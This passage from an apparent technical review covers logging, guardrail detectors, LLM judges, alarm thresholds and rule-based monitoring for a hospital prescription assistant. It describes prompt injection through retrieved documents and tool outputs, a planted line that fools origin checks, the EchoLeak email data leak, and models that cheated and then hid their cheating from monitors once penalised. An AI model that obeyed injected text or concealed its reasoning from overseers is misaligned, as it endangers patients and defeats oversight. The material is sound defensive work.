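| Live data poisoning | False feedback or documents skew the system | Source and signature of new documents |
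| Live model poisoning | Someone alters the deployed model | Hash of the model file |
| Sensitive data leakage | Private data reach the wrong person | Privacy scan result, and whether redaction followed |
| Cross-context disclosure | One user's data appear in another's session | Stored results served to a different user |
| Memorisation leakage | Outputs reveal training data | Runs of nearly identical queries |
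| Model theft | Someone copies the model | Large downloads from the model store |
| Watermark removal | Someone strips marks of origin from outputs | Whether the mark survives to delivery |
| Model drift | Behaviour changes over time | Versions of the model, prompt and document index |
| Misinformation | The system gives false or outdated answers | Confident wording with weak evidence |
| Misuse | People use the system for forbidden ends | Tool values far outside the usual range |

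Not all of these are the hospital's responsibility. Watermark removal and model theft mainly concern the developer, and a hospital that rents its model has no model file to check. Zhang and colleagues wrote a position paper, so they give reasons for each signal but don't measure how many attacks the signals would catch. They accept that a legitimate complex instruction can look just like a malicious one. The signals are therefore best used as inputs to detectors, which need their own testing.

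Injected instructions, meaning text that tries to redirect the assistant, can arrive in the patient's message, a retrieved document or a tool's output. The trace should keep the exact text of each message before any cleaning. For each retrieved document, it should record the identifier, rank, source, author, date and hash. The hash shows whether someone has changed the document since the hospital indexed it. The identifier lets an investigator find every other session that used the same document, which matters if that document repeatedly appears before safety violations.

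Tool outputs have a predictable format, which makes them easier to check. A potassium field should hold a number, so a paragraph of instructions there is a strong warning sign. Zhang and colleagues also log where outside text appears in the prompt, because models are more likely to follow text near the end.

The client itself must record where each text came from, because an attacker can write a false source into the text. In the replay study, a single planted line caused a simple origin check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking each result to the tool call that the client had issued prevented this.

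The assistant might leak sensitive data by including it in a reply or by retrieving a document the user has no right to see. For replies, Zhang and colleagues log the result of a privacy scan and compare the raw draft with the version sent. If the scan found sensitive data and the two versions are nearly identical, redaction has probably failed. For retrieval, they log the user, the query and the document together, so that software can compare each access with the user's permissions.

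The log can also expose sensitive data. In one of their examples, a travel assistant books a flight correctly, but the logging system stores the customer's card number and security code in plain text. They therefore track the share of sensitive fields that the software masks before storage, and who opens the logs.

**Model drift.** A system can start behaving differently because its users, documents, settings or model have changed. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a faulty update that fills a legal assistant's index with outdated case law. In a hospital, an update could similarly restore an old edition of the prescribing guidance. To catch this, the trace needs to include the index version, the time of the index's last update, and an approval record for every change to the prompt or settings. If the assistant's error rate doubled in June and the traces did not include versions, the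 hospital could not tell whether the cause was a new model, a bad index or a new group of patients.

### The conflict between logging and privacy

The renewal trace contains a patient's message, drug and blood tests. Removing the patient's name reduces the harm of a leak, but an investigator still needs the clinical details to see that the assistant ignored the cough.

Storing the content apart from the log can reduce the conflict. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the log holds hashes and basic facts such as the tool name and time, while the full content is encrypted and stored elsewhere. Each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. The protection depends on cooperation, because the software derives the keys for each batch of events from one batch key, and anyone who obtains that key, for instance through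 a subpoena, can read the whole batch.

Hashing may not hide a short value such as a patient number, because someone who finds the hash could compute the hash of every possible number until one matched. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key.

Deciding how long to keep the content is harder, and the law may set limits. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation requires. They would keep logs longer where incidents are more likely or more severe. They report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing.

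A hospital has good privacy reasons to sign such an agreement, but its own log then becomes the only one. Even the 30-day default would have been too short for the late follow-ups in Ojewale and colleagues' scenario, which came to light only after several months. Assistants with long-term memory need even longer retention. If an assistant saves a false statement and uses it a year later, an investigator can trace the mistake only if the record of the original session still exists. Shah and Kathrotia would therefore keep the source text for as long as the memory that came from it.

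### Making later changes detectable

After a patient comes to harm, someone at the hospital or its supplier may be tempted to edit the trace. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Ng and colleagues define a trace as a sequence of events, each with a type, a timestamp, a payload (its content) and a hash. The hash of event *i* is

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where H is a fixed hash function, eᵢ is the event and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the event before it. (A hash cannot cover itself, so eᵢ here has to mean the type, timestamp and payload.) The technique is much older than language models. *KYA* (2026), which describes an audit system for agents, traces it to papers from 1997 and 1998.

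Suppose an administrator edits the renewal trace so that the side-effect monitor appears to have raised a flag. The hash of that event no longer matches its content. Replacing the hash invalidates the next event's hash, which depends on the old value, and so on to the end of the trace. Someone with full control of the log could recompute every later hash to make the chain consistent, but the final hash would differ from the original. An outside party that received the original final hash at 09:17 could compare the two and detect the edit. Without an outside copy, the chain offers little protection against the log's owner.

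An outside copy can be simple. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider it sufficient for internal audits to use a hash chain with storage that nobody can overwrite, and suggest a timestamping service for a hospital and a supplier that agree on an auditor in advance. They recommend a public blockchain only when the parties have no neutral party they both trust, and put its cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events. Their full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering they tried, with no false alarms. This result is expected from the mathematics, so the test mainly shows that their code works. The system added about 48 microseconds per event, which is negligible next to a call to a language model.

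The chain does not prove that the trace was complete or true when the software wrote it. If a renewal bypassed the logging code, the chain has no gap to show it. A faulty client can record "pass" for a monitor that had crashed, and the chain will preserve the false entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals and that new entries may be false once an attacker controls the machine.

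Other records can fill part of this gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the events a client sent with the events the logging system received. A hospital could also match every order the pharmacy receives to a trace. An order without a trace would mean that either the logging failed or the order bypassed the controls.

### Shared formats and divided logs

Most agent products already log something. Ng and colleagues examined the public documentation of 12 agent systems and found that 11 capture tool outputs and 7 keep a fully structured log. But each product can use its own field names, so combining logs from several suppliers is laborious.

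The main attempt at a common vocabulary comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many companies use to monitor ordinary software. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation such as a model call or a tool run. The April 2026 version of *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for the model, the retrieved documents, the tool, its input values and its results. It has separate fields for the model the client requested and the model that answered, which helps detect unannounced version changes.

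By default, though, the software should not record instructions, inputs or outputs, because they are often large and sensitive. Recording retrieved documents and tool values is also optional. A hospital that kept the defaults could see that a renewal tool ran at 09:14:13, but not the drug, the dose or the patient's message. For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting references to it in the spans. The April version did not yet define a common way to write those references.

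The conventions are also still changing. Five successive releases altered them, according to the database company Greptime (2026). One release renamed the field for the model's supplier, so a dashboard that queried the old name would find nothing in the new records. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to a separate repository, which had issued no official release by 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). A hospital can still use the conventions, but it should keep to one version and add its own fields for what they leave out. Shah and Kathrotia found that current formats do not record how far to trust each source, what a summary dropped or how often the software acted on an approval.

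A common format does not oblige anyone to share their logs. Participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report said they had difficulty with logging across distributed infrastructure. Outside investigators can also lack the records they need. Researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, that allowed a malicious email to make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed it, but Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information why the existing defences had failed. They would have needed the prompts, outputs and change logs, which Microsoft held. A hospital can investigate an incident more easily if its contract requires each supplier to attach the same task identifier to its records, keep them for an agreed time and hand them over afterwards.

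### Why written reasoning is weaker evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text is also output from the model under investigation, so it may not explain what the model did. Ng and colleagues distinguish hard evidence, which ordinary software can check without relying on the model, from soft evidence, which is only as reliable as the model's own account. If the assistant writes that it has checked the patient's kidney function but the trace contains no call to read the blood tests, it did not look them up for this renewal.

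Sources disagree on whether to log the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models and versions, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and the supplier's contract may forbid customers to log it. Ezell and colleagues want it kept, though they accept that it does not always match the process that produced the action. They cite tests in which OpenAI's models wrote about cheating before they cheated. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) likewise argues that intent often appears in the reasoning before any action reveals it.

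Keeping the model's reasoning seems better than discarding it, where the contract allows. Tool calls show that the assistant renewed the drug, but not whether it overlooked the cough or noticed and dismissed it. The reasoning may suggest which, and the hospital can then test that explanation by running similar cases. However, developers can make the reasoning less useful. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for writing about cheating led them to hide it.

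Records of actions also have limits. The approval entry shows that someone signed with the physician's account at 09:16:40, but it cannot show whether the physician read the draft.

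## Detecting unsafe inputs and outputs

A hospital with a complete trace still has to work out which messages and drafts are unsafe. A detector is software that makes this judgement by taking in a piece of text and returning a verdict or a score. The main kinds are pattern and schema checks, trained classifiers, comparison of an answer with its sources, and a second language model used as a judge. They differ widely in speed and in what they can recognise, so most products combine several.

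### Pattern and schema checks

A pattern check searches text for a fixed shape, such as sixteen digits in a row, which may be a card number. A schema check tests whether data have the required structure, such as whether the days-of-supply field in a renewal holds a whole number. Both return a pass or fail in a tiny fraction of the time a language model call takes, so delay is no reason to leave them out.

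Guardrails AI, an open-source toolkit, adds a repair step. As Dong, Mu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safeguarding large language models*, the programmer specifies the output's format, and the toolkit checks each output against that specification. When an output fails, the toolkit sends the model a corrective prompt and checks the new answer, so the repair step delays only the outputs that fail.

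Pattern checks do badly when the same danger can take many forms. *AgentTrust* (2026) tested 50 handwritten patterns on actions that an agent proposed to take. The patterns raised no false alarms but missed 88.4% of the actions they should have blocked. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) tested a pattern-based guardrail on a set that included cases built to defeat it. The guardrail missed about 31% of violations, and about 27% of its blocks were mistaken. For the hospital, patterns work well for detecting invisible characters and card numbers and for checking the format of a renewal, but no list of patterns would identify a patient's "I keep barking like a seal" as a dry cough.

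### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort text into categories. It typically returns a probability, such as a 0.93 chance that a message contains injected instructions. According to Dong and colleagues, Meta's Llama Guard sorts both the user's message and the model's reply into categories that the operator defines in words.

Training a detector for its specific task can greatly reduce its errors. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) compared detectors on 238 harmless cases and 369 violations. A general model with no training for the task flagged 36% of the harmless cases and missed 15% of the violations, while the trained classifier flagged 0.4% and missed 1.6%. Each took about 22 milliseconds. However, the 0.4% is a single false alarm in 238 cases, which is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 2.3%. The test cases also came from the domain the classifier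 was built for, which is the easiest condition for it.

Delay also depends on load. In the tests reported in *Persona Guardrail* (2026), nine out of ten calls finished within 100 milliseconds at every load, but at 30 requests a second the slowest 1% took longer. A hospital should test a classifier with as much traffic as it gets in its busiest hour.

Classifiers, like the models they monitor, tend to fail on text unlike their training data. They also detect only predefined categories. A classifier for toxic language or prompt injection would pass the draft that renews lisinopril without mentioning the cough, because the draft is neither toxic nor an attack.

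### Comparing an answer with its sources

A groundedness check scores how well the source documents support an answer. Dong and colleagues report that TruLens, another open-source toolkit, can do this either by asking a language model to find the supporting passages or by using a smaller model that specialises in deciding whether one text follows from another.

Clinical versions usually split the answer into single claims and label each one as supported, contradicted or missing from the record. This works fairly well for hospital summaries. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that the automatic labels in a study by Chung and colleagues agreed with clinicians' on 89% of 13,290 claims. Longer answers take longer to check, since a draft with ten claims needs ten comparisons, unless the software runs them together.

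The check misses two kinds of error. It treats the source as true, so an answer that faithfully repeats outdated prescribing guidance passes. It also examines only what the answer contains, so it misses omissions. The record may support every sentence in the lisinopril draft (the drug, the dose, the last blood test), but the draft is dangerous because it doesn't address the cough. To catch that, a detector has to start from the patient's message and check whether the draft deals with each point in it.

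### A second language model as judge

A judge is a language model that receives the output, a written set of criteria (a rubric) and sometimes the sources, and returns a score, a label or a choice between two answers, often with an explanation. Judges are easier to adapt to a new question than any other kind of detector. For example, a hospital could ask one whether a draft responds to every symptom the patient reported.

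Using a language model as a checker adds delay. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, had language models judge whether pilots had correctly repeated an instruction. With a simple prompt, the median time was between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds per case. The median was 8.2 seconds for one model that reasoned at length on some cases. Such delays are tolerable for a draft waiting in a queue, but less so when each of 50 actions must be checked.

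Li and colleagues reviewed work published from January 2023 to February 2026, focusing on how closely clinicians agree with such judges. Across 13 studies that reported a simple agreement rate, judges and human experts agreed on 66% to 96% of cases, with a median of 83%. Agreement was highest when the task was narrow and the rubric explicit, and lower for subjective matters such as the quality of mental-health counselling (73%).

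Simple agreement flatters a judge when one label is much more common than the other. If 99.9% of drafts are safe, a judge that approves everything agrees with the clinicians 99.9% of the time and catches nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so a judge that approves everything has a kappa of zero. Across ten studies that reported kappa, Li and colleagues found values from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. In the study with the lowest value, simple agreement was 80%, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement.

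Other results in the review are more worrying for the use of judges as monitors. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with human annotators on medical concepts in their original form (κ = 0.78) but poorly once researchers had altered the concepts (κ = 0.24), which matters because a monitor has to detect errors. Another judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either figure. Judges also tended to reward fluent, confident writing. Some invented flaws or misdescribed the answer they were judging, and small changes to the prompt could make them stricter or more lenient. A judge may also make the same errors as the model it checks, as the radiology models did with each other.

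Most of this evidence is retrospective, from archived cases and benchmarks, and only five of the 134 studies dealt mainly with clinical safety and quality. Li and colleagues suggest "silent mode" trials, in which the judge scores real cases but clinicians do not see the scores. A hospital could run such a trial for a few months before letting a judge block anything.

### NeMo Guardrails and LlamaFirewall

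NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit for placing checks, called rails, on a model's inputs, outputs, dialogue, retrieved documents and tool execution. Successive releases have added detectors of every kind described above. Its pattern checks use YARA, a malware-detection tool, to look for injected code in outputs. The toolkit also supports multilingual safety classifiers and a fact-checker called AlignScore. Version 0.22.0 can check an answer while the model is writing it. It also exports traces in the OpenTelemetry format, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026) dates this version to 22 May 2026 and still listed it as the latest in June.

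Several steps in NeMo's dialogue rails take time. NeMo converts the user's message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the most similar requests among stored examples. It then calls a language model up to three times to identify what the user wants, choose the next step, and write the reply.

Published tests of NeMo report very different false-alarm rates and delays. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) ran its default rails on security logs. The model alone recognised 50 of 200 hostile inputs. With NeMo in front of it, 189 were recognised, with one false alarm among roughly a thousand harmless entries, but the median delay rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. Harmless entries took longest because they went through three model calls in sequence, while NeMo stopped most hostile ones early. In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses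 for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026), NeMo let no attacks through but blocked 16.2% of harmless inputs, with an average delay of just over 1.4 seconds. *AgentTrust* found that NeMo blocked 96.2% of safe agent actions, including routine programming commands.

Both of the harsher results come from researchers who were proposing a rival system, so they call for some caution. But the spread in the results is probably real. NeMo is a toolkit, so its error rates depend on the model behind the rails, the wording of the prompts and the traffic, and rails written for conversation may handle programming commands poorly. A hospital therefore can't assume that any of these figures apply to its own system.

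NeMo can cut the delay by running rails in parallel and by reusing stored results from earlier checks. Reuse helps most where users send the same text repeatedly, as they might to a public information line, and less with patients' messages, which are rarely identical.

Meta's LlamaFirewall, an open-source system for protecting agents, launched with three parts (The Hacker News, *Meta Launches LlamaFirewall Framework*, 2025). PromptGuard 2 is a classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injection. Agent Alignment Checks inspect an agent's reasoning for signs that someone has hijacked its goal. CodeShield looks for security flaws in code that the agent writes. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, who built the system, report that programmers can add their own scanners by writing a pattern or a prompt, and that Meta uses the system in production.

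The classifier comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Meta says the smaller one reduces delay and computation by up to 75%, with little loss of performance. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page still listed version 2 in August 2026. For the hospital assistant, PromptGuard could screen patients' messages and retrieved documents. CodeShield would have nothing to check, and the alignment check would depend on written reasoning, which is weak evidence of what a model is doing. None of the three parts checks for clinical errors.

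### Turning a score into an alarm

Classifiers and many judges return a score, so developers have to decide which scores should trigger an alarm. A threshold of 0.5 has no special meaning, even though it may look like a natural choice. The tutoring study set PromptGuard 2's threshold on a fifth of its labelled cases, aiming for at most 1% false alarms. Using labelled cases is sensible, but a threshold that gives 1% on a small sample may give 2% or 3% on new cases.

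*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a monitor that checks an output as it is produced. At each step t (a word, a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation), a separate model called a verifier gives a score sₜ, where a high score means that the output looks safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ.

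The false alarm risk is the probability that a safe output triggers an alarm at any step:

R(λ) = P(sₜ < λ for some t | the output is safe)

This covers the whole output, which matters because a detector with a 2% false alarm rate on each action and independent errors would raise at least one false alarm in 64% of safe 50-action tasks.

A higher threshold catches more unsafe outputs but also raises more false alarms. The operator therefore chooses a tolerable false alarm risk ε, collects n safe outputs that people have labelled, and takes the largest λ that satisfies

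n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

Here R̂(λ) is the share of those n outputs that would have triggered an alarm. The extra 1/(n + 1) is a safety margin that counts one further safe output as a false alarm. Suppose the hospital has 199 safe drafts and tolerates a false alarm rate of 5%. Nine false alarms give 9/200 + 1/200, which is exactly 5%, while ten give 5.5%. So the hospital chooses the highest threshold at which no more than nine of the 199 drafts trigger an alarm.

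This procedure, conformal risk control, guarantees that the false alarm risk is at most ε on average over the sets of examples the hospital might have collected. An unlucky set can still produce a threshold with a higher risk. A stricter version replaces the left-hand side with an upper confidence bound on the risk, and guarantees that the risk stays below ε with a chosen probability, such as 90%. At a 5% tolerance, conformal risk control needs at least 19 safe outputs to set any useful threshold, and the stricter version needs about 45.

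The same method can control the miss rate instead. The operator then uses unsafe examples and chooses the smallest threshold that meets the target. Schirmer and colleagues know of no other monitoring tool for language models that offers a guarantee on misses. But unsafe examples are much harder to find. If one draft in a thousand is unsafe, the operator has to label about 19,000 drafts to find 19 unsafe ones.

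These guarantees all assume that the labelled examples and future outputs are exchangeable, meaning roughly that shuffling them together would not change the statistics. A new clinic, a model update or an attacker who learns to avoid the detector breaks this assumption, and the formula does not show when this has happened. The UK AI Security Institute also warns in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that monitoring may become less reliable as models advance.

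### Comparison with sequential hypothesis testing

The single threshold looks only at the current score and ignores the history. Sequential hypothesis testing uses the history too. The version that Schirmer and colleagues compared with theirs, called e-valuator, estimates after each step how much more likely the scores so far would be in an unsafe output than in a safe one:

Mₜ = p(s₁, …, sₜ | unsafe) / p(s₁, …, sₜ | safe)

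E-valuator raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerable false alarm risk. For a 5% risk, the scores must be 20 times as likely under "unsafe" as under "safe". In theory, this keeps the false alarm risk within α however long the output runs. The two probabilities are unknown in practice, so e-valuator trains a classifier for every step to estimate the ratio. A variant called e-valuator-PAC instead uses further labelled examples to set the alarm level.

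On mathematical reasoning, the monitors checked step-by-step solutions from two models. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. Every method kept false alarms within its guaranteed limit except the original e-valuator, which exceeded the limit for Mistral at the 5% and 10% settings. It also caught the most wrong solutions at low tolerances, partly because it exceeded its limit. E-valuator-PAC and the stricter threshold method caught about the same number as each other. The threshold methods raised their alarms about halfway through a solution, much earlier than the e-valuators.

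The speed advantage is a little hard to interpret because each method's delay is measured only on the errors it caught. A method that also catches subtle errors, which may show up late, will look slower.

The researchers tested the monitors for harmful content on two datasets. The first contains red-teaming conversations, in which people tried to provoke a model into misbehaving, and Llama Guard served as the verifier. All the monitors kept false alarms under control, but each caught less than 80% of the harmful conversations. E-valuator-PAC did best. The second dataset, FineHarm, came with a verifier that its creators had trained on the same kind of data. The threshold methods did best on this dataset and caught nearly all the harmful content.

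The quality of the verifier thus made more difference than the choice of statistics. With the false alarm rate set at 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to around 50% when the researchers replaced the verifier for Mistral with the model's own confidence in each word, which takes almost no computation. A hospital with a limited budget should probably spend it on a verifier trained on its own kind of drafts and use the simple threshold. Few hospitals could tolerate false alarms on 30% of safe drafts, though, even to catch over 90% of unsafe ones.

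### The base-rate problem

Even a far lower false alarm rate can overwhelm the staff. If the assistant produces 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are unsafe, a monitor with a 5% miss rate and a 2% false alarm rate catches 95 of the unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 1,998 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5%, are real.

In general, if a share π of outputs is unsafe, m is the miss rate and f is the false alarm rate, then

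share of alarms that are real = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

When unsafe outputs are rare, f dominates. A perfect miss rate would raise the share of real alarms only from 4.5% to 4.8%. Reducing false alarms does much more:

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,998 | 95 | 4.5% |
| 1% | 999 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 95 | 90% |

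Benchmarks contain so many unsafe cases that they hide how often a classifier's alarms would be false when unsafe outputs are rare. In the COGNIT-Guard test, 61% of the cases were violations, and all but one of the classifier's 364 alarms were correct. With the same error rates, only 19% of alarms would be correct if one output in a thousand were unsafe. If the false alarm rate were actually 2.3%, which the test cannot rule out, that share would fall to 4%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 safe cases with no false alarms.

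Researchers often report how well a detector ranks unsafe cases above safe ones, but this measure can be misleading. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites PrefixGuard, a monitor tested on four sets of agent tasks, as evidence that good ranking does not ensure useful alarms when the false alarm rate has to be low.

One remedy is to run a fast detector on every output and a slower judge only on the outputs it flags. Suppose the judge confirms 90% of the real alarms and mistakenly confirms 5% of the false ones. The hospital is left with about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly half are real, and the judge has run on 2,093 outputs instead of 100,000. However, the hospital misses nine or ten more cases. The calculation assumes that the judge does not tend to make the same mistakes as the detector.

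A hospital cannot learn its monitor's error rates from live figures alone. *Persona Guardrail* notes that the share of requests a guardrail blocks does not estimate either error rate, because someone has to establish which blocks were right. Reviewing the alarms reveals the false ones, but misses are much harder to find. In the example, five unsafe outputs are among the 97,907 that raised no alarm, so a reviewer who checked 1,000 of those at random would have about a 95% chance of finding none. The hospital would do better to plant drafts with known errors and count how many the monitor catches.

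### Weighting errors by consequence

So far, we have counted every miss equally. Suppose that 10 of the 100 unsafe outputs could seriously injure someone and the other 90 would cause only a wasted phone call. A monitor that misses five of the minor ones has the same 5% miss rate as one that misses five of the serious ones. If the hospital counts a serious miss as 20 times as bad as a minor one, the weighted miss rates are 1.7% and 34%, respectively.

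Chang and colleagues, a team led by Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, built a benchmark around this idea for air traffic control. They presented it at the language-processing conference EMNLP on 24 October 2026, according to *AI Safety Failures Standard Metrics Miss* (Voss, 2026). Forty controllers from China, Singapore and India rated how serious it would be to lose or misread each kind of information, and the researchers turned the ratings into weights. A callsign (the name of the flight), runway or altitude has a weight of 1.0, a heading 0.8, a condition such as "after passing RIVER" 0.5, a speed or radio frequency 0.4, and the name of the controller to contact 0.2.

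Models then had to extract the actions and details from 500 real instructions. A simple weighted score is the weight of the details the model got right divided by the total weight. Chang and colleagues considered this too forgiving, because several correct minor details can offset a wrong altitude. They preferred a geometric score:

score = exp[ Σ wᵢ log(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ ]

where wᵢ is the weight of detail i, mᵢ is 1 if the model got it right and 0 if not, and ε is 0.00001 (unrelated to the risk level above). In one of their examples, a model reads "descend flight level 240" as 250. The simple score is 0.68 and the geometric score is 0.02. Naming the wrong controller to contact costs much less, giving 0.92 and 0.39.

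The strongest model with a basic prompt, gpt-5.4, scored 0.737 on a conventional measure that treats all details equally and 0.541 on the geometric score. For a single instruction, the geometric formula reduces to ε raised to the power of the share of weight the model got wrong, so it ranks errors in the same order as the simple weighted score but penalizes them more, by an amount that depends on ε. The main rankings of models held when the researchers varied ε, but the gap between the two scores has no natural scale, so its size should not be taken too literally. A simpler and more informative result is that gpt-5.4 got every action and every required detail right in only 44% of instructions.

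The weighting also appears to reflect what controllers consider acceptable. On 200 outputs, their acceptability ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the geometric score, 0.59 with the simple weighted score and 0.44 with the conventional measure.

The second part of the benchmark is closer to monitoring. The models had to judge 1,000 readbacks, in which pilots repeat each instruction so that the controller can catch mistakes. Most of the readbacks contained a planted error. Gpt-4o-mini and qwen-plus were almost equally good at deciding whether a readback was correct (79% and 78%), but gpt-4o-mini rated the danger too low in 46% of cases, compared with 5% for qwen-plus. As in the radiology study, anyone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the more dangerous model.

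A model can achieve a low rate of underestimates by calling everything dangerous, so its overall accuracy also matters. Llama-3.1-8B underestimated the danger in 3% of cases but assigned the right level in only 24%. Extra training that gave more weight to critical details raised its accuracy to 94%, but its underestimates rose to 8%. Models also remained weak on conditions attached to instructions. For example, "climb to flight level 350" and "climb to flight level 350 after RIVER" share most of their words but authorise the climb at different times.

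Chang and colleagues deliberately balanced the types of readback, so their figures do not estimate how often errors occur on real radio channels. They do not regard any of the models as ready for air traffic control. The weights would not transfer to a hospital, whose own pharmacists and physicians would have to rate the consequences of a draft getting the drug, dose, patient or follow-up date wrong.

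Those ratings could also set the alarm threshold. If a missed error costs C_miss and a needless review costs C_review, an alarm is worth raising whenever the probability that the draft is unsafe exceeds

C_review / (C_review + C_miss)

If the hospital judges a missed dose error to be 500 times as bad as a needless review, it should flag any draft with more than a 0.2% chance of containing one. If missing an awkward greeting is only as bad as a needless review, the threshold is 50%. The rule works only if two in every thousand drafts that score 0.2% are unsafe, which the hospital would have to check against its own labelled cases.

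## Checking actions against explicit rules

Runtime verification means writing requirements as exact rules and checking a program against them while it runs. For example, a rule might require an assistant to look up a patient's allergies before renewing her drug. Ordinary code can check this with a yes or a no from the trace, which is the record of the assistant's actions, so no detector is needed to score text. Because the check uses only the trace, a hospital can apply it to a rented model without access to the model's weights.

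### One rule, from a sentence to a state machine

Each entry in a trace is an event, such as a tool call, its result or a signature. The trace is finite because every task ends. A safety property is a precise statement of what must never happen in a trace. If a trace violates one, it does so at a particular event, and no later event can undo the violation. An example is "The assistant never issues a renewal before an allergy check." Computer scientists call "The patient eventually gets a reply" a liveness property instead, because a reply may still come at any point before the task ends.

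Adding a deadline to a liveness property turns it into a safety property. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this for a traffic law that requires a car to move off within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. The monitor starts a countdown at the green light, cancels it if the car moves, and records a violation if time runs out. A hospital could check the rule "tell the physician within five events of finding an allergy" the same way.

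In words, the allergy rule is that the assistant must not issue a renewal until an allergy check has come back clear. (A renewal counts as issued when the client puts it in the physician's queue.) Temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, expresses the rule as

(¬renew) W clear

The symbol ¬ means "not", and W ("weak until") means that the left side must hold at every event until the right side happens, or for the whole trace if it never happens. A task with no renewal therefore satisfies the rule.

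A monitor can enforce this with three states. It starts in "Unchecked" and changes state according to the table.

| Current state | Clear allergy check | Renewal | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | Checked | Violated | Unchecked |
| Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Here are a safe and an unsafe trace, with the monitor's state after each event.

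| Step | Safe trace | State | Unsafe trace | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read medication list | Unchecked | Read medication list | Unchecked |
| 2 | Allergy check: clear | Checked | Search prescribing guidance | Unchecked |
| 3 | Renew lisinopril | Checked | Renew lisinopril | Violated |

The monitor stores only its current state, so each event takes one table lookup however long the trace becomes.

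A monitor that runs after step 3 can only report the violation. For runtime enforcement, the client has to submit the proposed renewal to the monitor first. If the renewal would lead to "Violated", the client refuses it and the monitor stays in "Unchecked". The assistant can then run the allergy check and try again.

The three-state machine has a serious flaw, though, because a clear check for one patient would unlock a renewal for another. A better rule compares the details of the two calls:

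∀c : Renew. ∃c′ : AllergyCheck. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.patient = c.patient ∧ c′.drug = c.drug ∧ c′.result = clear

Each renewal c requires an earlier (≺) allergy check c′ that covered the same patient and drug and came back clear. The monitor now needs a separate three-state machine for each pair of patient and drug. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) write an airline's policies in this form. One of their rules lets an agent cancel a reservation only after confirming that the passenger has not flown any part of the trip.

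### Where the rules come from

Someone has to think of the allergy rule before software can enforce it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation and autonomous driving, is a systematic way to find such rules. Analysts use it to look for accidents that arise from interactions between components, even when each component works as designed. They first draw the system as a hierarchy of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. In the hospital, the physician directs the assistant, the assistant commands the renewal tool, and the patient's record supplies feedback.

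The analysts then follow a chain that *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes as running from loss to hazard to unsafe control action to constraint. For the allergy rule, the chain is:

- **Loss:** a drug injures a patient.
- **Hazard:** a renewal for a drug to which the patient is allergic is waiting for a signature.
- **Unsafe control action:** the assistant calls the renewal tool before the allergy result arrives.
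- **Constraint:** the client refuses any renewal without an earlier clear check.

For each command, analysts ask what could go wrong if the controller gives it, withholds it, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon. Asking about withheld commands reveals a different hazard, that the assistant never prepares the renewal and the patient runs out of blood-pressure tablets. The allergy rule does not prevent this, since an assistant that refused every renewal would still comply with it.

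*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents. Its example is a calendar assistant that can list events, change them and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. No attacker is involved and every tool works, but the assistant moves the meeting and discloses details of the appointment in its email to colleagues.

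Their analysis starts from people:

1. List everyone the system affects, here the user and the other attendees.
2. List what each of them values, such as privacy for the user and prompt news for the attendees.
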